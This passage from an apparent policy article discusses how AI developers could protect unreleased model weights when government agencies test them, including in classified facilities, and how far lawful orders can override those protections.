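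Microsoft said its partnership with CAISI was needed to build trust and confidence in advanced AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. It is the only one of the five developers not listed as a signer of the accord, though it has shown in Israel that it will cut off a military customer. xAI signed the accord, and its clearest defence of its secrets is its lawsuit against California's training-data law. That case is about public disclosure, so it is weak evidence of which government testers xAI trusts.

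These differences partly reflect the companies' businesses. Google and Microsoft sell cloud services, so they can offer an agency a secure place to run a model while their own staff keep control of the machines. The companies' public statements also leave out any private demands. CBS News noted that neither the companies nor the administration has to reveal whether a company took part in a review.

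### A classified facility without an outside connection

An agency would prefer to ask its secret questions in a classified facility with no outside connection, but most of the developer's protections fail there. If the NSA wanted to test an unreleased model in such a facility for 30 days, the developer couldn't host the model. It would have to deliver the weights on encrypted drives, and the agency would run them on its own machines.

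When the model runs in the agency's facility, the developer no longer sees the questions or the answers. The facility may keep detailed logs, but the agency controls them. The developer can't cut off access if it suspects misuse, and the agency's administrators could change any rate limit or expiry date in the software. An enclave would be weaker there than on a commercial cloud, because the agency has physical access to the chips and the developer can't check the enclave's signed fingerprint from outside. The contract would still apply, but the developer probably wouldn't find out if the agency broke it.

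In such a facility, the agency can ask about real warheads, or about flaws in its own secret networks, without showing the questions to anyone at the company. This is a good reason to use one, because testers who have to invent harmless versions of their questions may miss dangers that the real ones would reveal. But the company also would not know if analysts used the model to attack a foreign network.

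Some protections could remain. The developer could send cleared employees to watch the test and see the drives destroyed, though they couldn't be sure that nobody had already copied the weights. It could install its own sealed servers, which would make tampering easier to notice. Or a cloud company could run the machines. Amazon, which helped with the NNSA's tests of Claude, operates classified data centres for intelligence agencies with its own cleared staff. The agency would then have to get Amazon's help or break in to copy the weights. But Amazon wants the agency's business, so the developer would have to trust Amazon to refuse.

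Keeping most of the test out of the facility would probably be safer. If only 200 of 2,000 tasks are classified, the developer could host the other 1,800 and keep its logs of them. For the classified tasks, it could send a version of the model that works only on the subject being tested. The agency would still have a copy of some weights, but they would be less useful. However, the two sets of results would be harder to compare.

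### What a lawful order can override

No protection can reliably stop a state from taking a model if it has the legal power to order the developer to hand it over. A test agreement doesn't prevent Congress from passing a new law, and the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Possessing the weights can also matter little. The export controls in June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though it kept both models' weights and logs.

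A developer that encrypts its weights could still comply with an order to hand them over, because it has to be able to decrypt them to run and improve the model. Apple, by contrast, could truthfully say that it had no key when Britain demanded access to customers' encrypted files. An AI developer could split its keys among employees in several countries. That would slow a forced handover, but it would also slow the developer's own work, and a government could still pressure the employees within its reach.

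Technical and contractual protections can, however, make it harder for an agency to take a model without an order. If the agency can't copy the weights or reuse the answers during a test, the state has to demand the model from the developer. The developer may then be able to challenge the demand, although in Britain it might have to do so in secret.
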